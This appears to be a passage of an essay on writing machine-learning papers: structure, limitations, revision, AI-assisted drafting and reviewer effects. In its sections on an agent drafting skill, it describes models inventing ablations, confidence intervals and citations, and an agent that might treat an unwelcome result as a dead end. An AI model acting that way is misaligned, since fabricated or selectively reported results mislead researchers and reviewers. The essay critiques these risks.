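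The main result was harder to put first in a paper on evaluating adversarial robustness, meaning how well a model withstands inputs designed to fool it. The message was that almost everyone gets such evaluations wrong and the reader probably will too. Carlini expected readers who met this at the start to think "well, not me" and lose interest, so the plan was to build up evidence until they reached the conclusion themselves. But anyone who stops reading early misses that conclusion. An author could still open with a useful protocol for evaluating robustness and hold back only the claim that the reader will probably get it wrong.

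### Method and results

Farquhar advises that the method section should rarely start after page 2 and almost never after page 3, because readers should be eager to reach what is new and lose interest when details delay them. Someone who knows the background and trusts the experiments should be able to read this section alone and know what the authors did and why. Farquhar keeps it short by presenting only the final design. If there were three plausible ways to measure distance, for example, Farquhar would describe the chosen one in the method section and compare them in an appendix.

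A results section usually follows. But if the claims depend on different kinds of experiment, Nanda gives each kind its own section, because readers would otherwise forget the first method before they reached its results. Mensh and Kording turn the steps of the argument into headings, so the team would write "Tuning alone recovers six points" instead of "Experiment 1". This helps the many people who don't read in order. In *How, and why, science and health researchers read scientific (IMRAD) papers*, a 2024 survey, only 46% of established researchers and 29% of research students read the results text in its printed position.

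For each experiment, Farquhar wants the author to name the claim it supports and the exact lines or points on the graph that support that claim. The author should then check the description of the graph two or three times. Farquhar very often reviews papers that misdescribe their own graphs.

### Related work

Foerster puts related work straight after the introduction and uses it to cover a paper's "siblings", which are other attempts at the same problem. The ideas that the new method builds on, its "ancestors", go in the background section that follows. For each sibling, the author explains how its assumptions or method differ, and then either includes it in the experiments or explains why it doesn't apply. This lets a specialist judge the choice of baselines before seeing any scores.

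Foerster doesn't defend this position specifically, but argues that a shared order lets readers process papers quickly. Maddison compares the format to an API, the fixed interface one program uses to request what it needs from another. In the same way, readers who skim a paper in the standard format know where to look. Maddison adds that reviewers largely expect the format, so a paper that departs too far from it may confuse them and be harder to publish.

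Putting related work late lets readers reach the new material sooner. If the introduction ends partway down page 2, related work and background must fit in about a page to stay within Farquhar's limit. Nanda thinks the few comparisons that matter should already be in the introduction, and that much of the rest of the related work section is there out of politeness or to show effort. Farquhar puts the section before or after the results depending mostly on whether the results use baselines that are easy to describe in it. The team could put it late because its paper is about its own component. If the paper instead claimed that other researchers' gains came from tuning, readers would need to know about those researchers' papers first.

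The position of the related work section probably matters less than its content, and Farquhar and Foerster agree on the content. A list of what each earlier paper did is of little use. The author should group earlier papers by approach and explain why the new paper does something different.

### Limitations and the conclusion

Farquhar and Nanda discuss limitations near the end, and Foerster includes them with the results. Some conferences require a separate limitations section. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, studied 16,067 of these sections from ACL and EMNLP, two language-processing conferences. Fewer than 10% of papers had one before it became compulsory in late 2022, and all had one by EMNLP 2025. The section typically comes after the conclusion and has a median length of about 140 words.

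Authors often soften limitations. When the text right after a limitation is not another limitation, it is future work 40% of the time. In 2025, 90 papers had a limitations section that never stated a limitation, and some only mentioned possible extensions. Farquhar is suspicious of the phrase "future work" because it often means work that was too much effort and not promising enough to do.

When a paper puts its results first and its limitations last, readers who stop early get the claims without the qualifications. Farquhar even lets the introduction be "a little boosterish", leaving full honesty for later. It seems safer to put any limitation that changes the meaning of the main claim right beside that claim. For the team, "one model and one test" belongs in the abstract, while the range of learning rates it tried can come later. An author can also use the method that James and colleagues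 automated, which matches each claim in the abstract and introduction to the passage, figure or table that supports it.

The reviewer instructions in *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, call for reviewers to reward authors' candour, though authors may fear that reviewers will use it against them. Nanda thinks much better of papers that state their limitations up front, but isn't sure whether this makes them easier or harder to publish.

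Foerster, unlike Farquhar and Nanda, wants a conclusion, which should briefly recap the paper and look ahead. Carlini considers the conclusion the worst part of most papers, but recommends writing a better one that briefly reminds readers of the facts and then answers "so what?" Carlini often writes the best possible conclusion before starting the research, and drops the project if there would be nothing to say beyond the results.

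The conclusion is also worth keeping for readers who skim. In the *International Evidence-Based Medicine Survey of the Veterinary Profession* (2016), 68% of the veterinarians who read papers named the conclusions among the parts they most commonly read, second only to the abstract at 77%. Machine learning researchers may have different habits, but a short conclusion that makes a real point takes very little effort or space.

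### Results that don't fit the story

All this advice favours a simple story, and Nanda warns that a good story tempts authors to ignore results that contradict it. Carlini wants every experiment and figure to serve a single idea, and authors could use that rule to justify cutting almost anything. Farquhar presents only the final design, which carries the same risk if the appendix leaves out the failures.

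Bold stories also seem to attract attention. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) compared the abstracts of 8,485 ICLR submissions with versions that a language model wrote in 30 styles from the same methods and results. They used the comparisons to score how boldly each author had written, separately from how good the results were. The scores ran from about −4.7 to 4.5. Each extra point was associated with about 24 more citations, even after controlling for reviewers' ratings, and boldness had almost no relation to those ratings. Authors who write boldly may also promote their papers more, so the wording may not be the cause. Still, authors who want citations have a reason to prefer the version without caveats.

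Nanda advises authors to look for flaws in their own account, during the research and again while writing. They should assume that they have made a mistake and that their argument has a hole, and try to find both. They should also ask how the evidence could be true but the claim false, get experienced colleagues to try the same, and run experiments to test any possible flaws they find. Nanda reads bold claims expecting them to be false, and usually gives up on a paper if its authors haven't checked an obvious objection.

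Suppose the team had started with the story that its component adds seven points. If they had asked how that could be false, they would soon have thought of tuning, and then of the run that scored 77%. That run ruins the story, and the paper would be simpler and more exciting without it. Nanda judges evidence by whether it should change a reader's beliefs about the claims, and the same test applies to unwelcome results. The 77% result plainly passes, so it belongs in the main text, preferably in the abstract.

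Self-criticism doesn't catch everything. In one project, Nanda worked out which algorithm a small network should be using before the key evidence came in, and felt very confident. Later work showed that the network used a different algorithm from the same branch of mathematics. This is one reason Nanda wants authors to publish their code and enough detail for others to check the result.

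## Drafting and revising, by hand and with AI

Once authors know their main result and where it belongs, they can start to write. Nanda, Farquhar and Foerster all recommend starting with a short summary, expanding it into an outline, and only then writing prose, because an outline is much easier to change than a finished draft.

### From claims to prose

Nanda suggests first reducing the project to its main claims, with a reason to care about each and ideally one to three experiments supporting it. To do this, the author might explain the project aloud to a colleague, plan a talk about it, or give the research notes to a language model and ask for the key points, then check the short version for anything missing or misleading. Before writing more, Nanda would verify at least three quarters of the experiments worth mentioning and, if possible, redo the critical ones in a different way.

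The claims then grow into an outline. Foerster gives each idea one line, which later becomes one paragraph. The line stays above the finished paragraph as a comment in the source file, where colleagues can see it but readers of the paper can't. Part of the invented team's outline could be:

- Authors often credit a new component with gains that come from tuning.
- We put equal effort into tuning the model with and without our component.
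- Tuning alone takes the model from 71% to 77%.
- The component adds one more point, which may be noise.

A colleague could read these lines in a few seconds and ask how well the component works without the extra tuning. The team would then have to run another experiment and add a line, but wouldn't have to rewrite anything.

Farquhar writes in stages, starting with sections, then paragraphs, then the key ideas in each paragraph, and finally sentences. He asks the team for comments at every stage. Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, finds it far quicker to comment on an outline than on eight pages of dense prose.

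Foerster also writes the abstract as early as possible, even before the results are final, so that if the story doesn't make sense, there is still time to fix the experiments. An abstract written that early is partly a prediction, and the authors have to be willing to change it when the results turn out differently.

After the first full draft, Foerster tries to delete about a third of the words. Much of the excess is filler. In one of Foerster's examples, "can be reformulated as a special subset of" becomes "is a special instance of". Farquhar also cuts words first, but later cuts whole sentences and subsections, because text is painful to read when every sentence is equally compact. Past a certain point, it is better to include fewer ideas than to keep shortening sentences. Nanda chooses which parts to drop by asking what would go wrong without each one.

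### Testing the text on readers

Authors can't find every unclear passage by rereading, because they remember what they meant by each sentence and don't notice what it leaves out. This is called the illusion of transparency.

Farquhar expects every reader to misunderstand something and thinks the author's job is to find out why and fix it. Readers rarely know why they misunderstood a passage and may not realise that they did, so the author has to work backwards from the mistake to the words that caused it.

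Suppose a colleague reads the team's draft and thinks that tuning alone gives 78%. The team could point to the correct figure, 77%, in the results section, but if they look for the cause of the confusion, they might find that the introduction uses "our tuned model" for the version with the component, while the results section uses it for the version without. The colleague read both passages correctly, and checking the numbers would not have revealed the problem. Giving the two versions different names would fix it.

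Some misunderstandings aren't worth fixing. Farquhar accepts that no text works for every audience and that authors sometimes have to choose one. Still, when a reader misunderstands, it makes sense to suspect the text first, because the author can change it.

Farquhar recommends reading the paper aloud, marking up a printed copy in red ink, and showing it to other people. It doesn't matter if these readers rush, because reviewers will too. Nanda suggests that authors without a willing supervisor swap papers with someone who has the same deadline.

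A language model can also serve as a test reader. Farquhar asks the model to paraphrase the text, and treats each wrong paraphrase as a sign that the explanation could be better. This test probably catches fewer unclear passages now than it did in 2024, because a stronger model may work out what the author meant from a passage that would still confuse a tired reviewer.

### How long it takes

Perez allows two to four weeks or more for a paper, and expects a first paper to be at the longer end. This includes time for more experiments, which authors often find they need when they try to explain their main results clearly. Nanda advises switching from research to writing a month before a conference deadline, and Foerster wants a complete draft a week before it. An author could follow all three by spending about three weeks on the draft and the extra experiments, and the last week on revision.

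Nanda would divide the time equally among the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else, reasoning that each part deserves effort in proportion to the number of people who read it multiplied by how long they spend on it. In a month of twenty working days, that means five days on an abstract of perhaps 150 words, and five on the method, results, related work and appendices together.

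Nanda says he is only half joking about the equal split, but the Hermes skill repeats it as a plain instruction. The split is a useful correction for authors who would otherwise write the abstract in the last hour. It seems wrong as a literal schedule, because the neglected quarter contains the details that let other researchers check the work.

### Letting a model write the draft

Advice about AI drafting has changed quickly. In 2024, Farquhar thought almost nobody should draft text with language models, but suggested using them for harsh criticism and help with formatting and plots. In 2025, Nanda suggested that authors with writer's block give a model their outline and some relevant papers and ask for a first draft. Nanda warned against copying the draft into the paper, but thought it might contain good ideas or be bad enough to provoke the author into writing.

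An agent using the Hermes skill writes a full draft by default. If it is confident about the contribution, it writes the whole paper and then asks for feedback. If it is less sure, it still writes the draft but flags the doubtful parts. Even with major unknowns, it asks only one or two questions before it starts. It should wait for the researcher only in a few cases, such as when the results seem incomplete or support several contradictory framings.

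Orchestra Research, which wrote the skill, knows that this is risky. It warns that a model without access to the real data will invent ablations and confidence intervals when it revises a paper. The skill has several safeguards:

| Safeguard | What the agent does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Map of claims | Matches every planned experiment to a claim, and skips any experiment without one | It may skip an experiment that would have changed the claim |
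| Experiment log | Before drafting, records what each experiment tested, its setup, its main number, any surprises and all failures | A mistake in the log ends up in the paper |
| Citation check | Finds each cited paper in at least two sources, downloads the reference instead of recalling it, and confirms that the paper contains the claim | It may cite a real paper but miss a more relevant one |
| Number check | Gives a fresh agent only the paper and the result files, and has it trace every number | A correct number can support a misleading claim |

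If a citation fails any step, the agent leaves a visible placeholder and tells the researcher. The skill gives an error rate of about 40% for AI-generated citations as the reason, but it cites no source, and the rate would depend heavily on the model. Whatever the rate, researchers now have a strong reason to check. arXiv, the website where most machine learning researchers post their papers before peer review, can suspend authors for a year if a submission contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output. Examples in CERN Courier (2026) include invented references and notes that the model left in the text. According to a statement quoted by 404 Media, such evidence means that arXiv can't trust anything in the paper.

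The safeguards are good at catching fabrication, but the hypothetical team's problem was a true number in a misleading comparison. The claim that the component adds seven points would pass the number check, since 71% and 78% are both in the result files. The skill also tells the agent to keep a journal of its experiments, choose the path that "best supports the paper's claims", and put dead ends in the appendix. An agent that has already settled on the seven-point claim could treat the 77% run as a dead end. Other rules in the skill should prevent this, because they call for strong baselines and forbid putting critical evidence only in the appendix. But the agent has to decide which rule applies, and the skill tells it not to ask the researcher which results to highlight.

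### Whether authors need to write to understand

Three of Farquhar's reasons against AI drafts were about the models of 2024, which wrote annoying, long-winded prose, explained new ideas poorly, and were worse than good human writers. Models have improved so much since then that these reasons are now weak. Farquhar also argues that bad writers need practice, and that people learn more about their own work by thinking carefully about how to describe it. These two reasons are about the author, so they apply however good the model is.

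Nanda agrees that authors learn by writing, and has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up. Perez's missing experiments are another example. These are experienced researchers describing their own work, so the effect is probably real, but their accounts can't show how large it is. A proper test would have some authors write their own papers and give others a model's draft, then question both groups about the weaknesses of their results.

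The best reply to Farquhar is that an agent can notice missing experiments too. The Hermes skill sends the agent back to the experiments if the results are inconclusive or a likely ablation is missing. The paper could then improve as much as if the author had written it, but the author would learn nothing. That may be acceptable for an experienced researcher with a routine result, but it is bad for a student, who is writing partly to learn, and for anyone who has to answer reviewers' questions.

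Novices may also be the least able to correct a model's draft. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors edited abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. On average they changed the AI's abstracts less, but authors with doctorates changed them substantially more. Authors also edited abstracts less when they found them readable. The paper interprets these results as a sign that less experienced authors mistake fluency for quality. That fits the data, but people with doctorates may simply be fussier about prose.

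Asking a model only to polish the text is safer, but even that can change a claim. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which tests how writing style affects AI reviewers, rewrites one sentence in several styles that are meant to keep its content. In the original, papers in different styles "also differ" in content and quality. In a version that imitates a native speaker, they "tend to differ", and in a more confident version, they "invariably differ". These claims are all different, so an author who had matched the original to the evidence would have to notice the change.

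Authors probably learn much more from choosing the claims, looking for ways they could be false and putting them in order than from composing the sentences. If so, a sensible compromise when time is short is for the author to write the summary and outline by hand, let a model expand them, and then check each paragraph of the draft against its line in the outline. By default, the skill has the agent propose both the contribution and the prose, so the author gives up the more valuable part of the work.

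### Whether better writing changes reviewers' judgments

The best evidence comes from economics. In *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), two professional editors together spent about six hours on each of 30 papers by doctoral students, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction, without changing the technical content. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and edited versions of five others, without knowing about the editing. Eighteen writing experts judged the quality of the prose in the same way.

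The writing experts rated the edited papers 0.6 standard deviations better written. The economists rated them 0.2 standard deviations better as papers, or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The economists also estimated that they would accept an edited paper for a conference about 67% of the time, compared with 59% for an unedited one. That is a gain of 8.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14. They put the chance of getting into a good journal 4.1 percentage points higher for the edited papers.

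Feld and colleagues conclude that editing is particularly useful for badly written papers. Editing raised the chance of conference acceptance by 11 percentage points for the worse-written half and 6 for the better-written half, but that 5-point difference could easily be random. The evidence that editing helps on average is stronger.

The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper, so the result is most relevant to quick decisions, such as a reviewer's first impression. A careful reviewer might care less about the prose. Feld and colleagues found only one earlier experiment of this kind, by J. Scott Armstrong in 1980. In that experiment, experts instead thought less of management research when its conclusions were easier to read. But Armstrong used four papers and changed only one section of each, so the newer study deserves much more weight.

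Machine learning reviewers may react differently. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two sets of reviewers also suggests that chance has a large influence on their decisions, and editing can't change that. But six hours is very little work for a gain of eight points, if a similar gain carries over to machine learning papers.

Editing can also do harm. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compares editing by people and language models. Abstracts that began below the median improved on all five measures of writing, while those that began above it lost about 14 points for coherence and 12 for framing. Part of this pattern would appear even if the editing did nothing, because an abstract that scored high partly by luck will tend to score lower the second time. But abstracts above the median still gained slightly in economy, so luck may not explain the whole pattern.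 An author with a good abstract should compare the edited version with the original before accepting the changes.

### Polish when it costs nothing

Farquhar gives another reason to care about neat figures and clean sentences. They take effort, so they show that the authors care about the work, which makes it slightly more likely that they also checked their code carefully. Because this reasoning depends on effort, polish is much weaker evidence of care if a model can add it to a careless paper in a minute.

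*Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) scored abstracts with the writing tool Grammarly and found that, soon after ChatGPT's release, writing improved significantly among authors from some non-English language groups. This reduces a disadvantage that had nothing to do with their physics, but it also means that readers can infer less from fluent English. Singh (2025) argues that presentation no longer means what it used to on arXiv, now that models can produce papers that look like scholarship.

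It is unclear how well polish still predicts a paper's quality. A lack of polish may now be a stronger sign of a weak paper than it used to be, because an author who leaves in obvious errors has skipped a check that takes almost no effort. Clear writing also still helps readers understand a paper. Feld and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Freeling and colleagues, in which students understood scientific abstracts better when the writing had been improved.

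AI has also made it easier to produce papers in bulk. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced a new limit on submissions. Since October 1, 2026, each submitter can post at most two new papers a month. An author who spends a month writing each paper, as Nanda advises, will stay under this limit. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns submitting, since it doesn't apply to co-authors.
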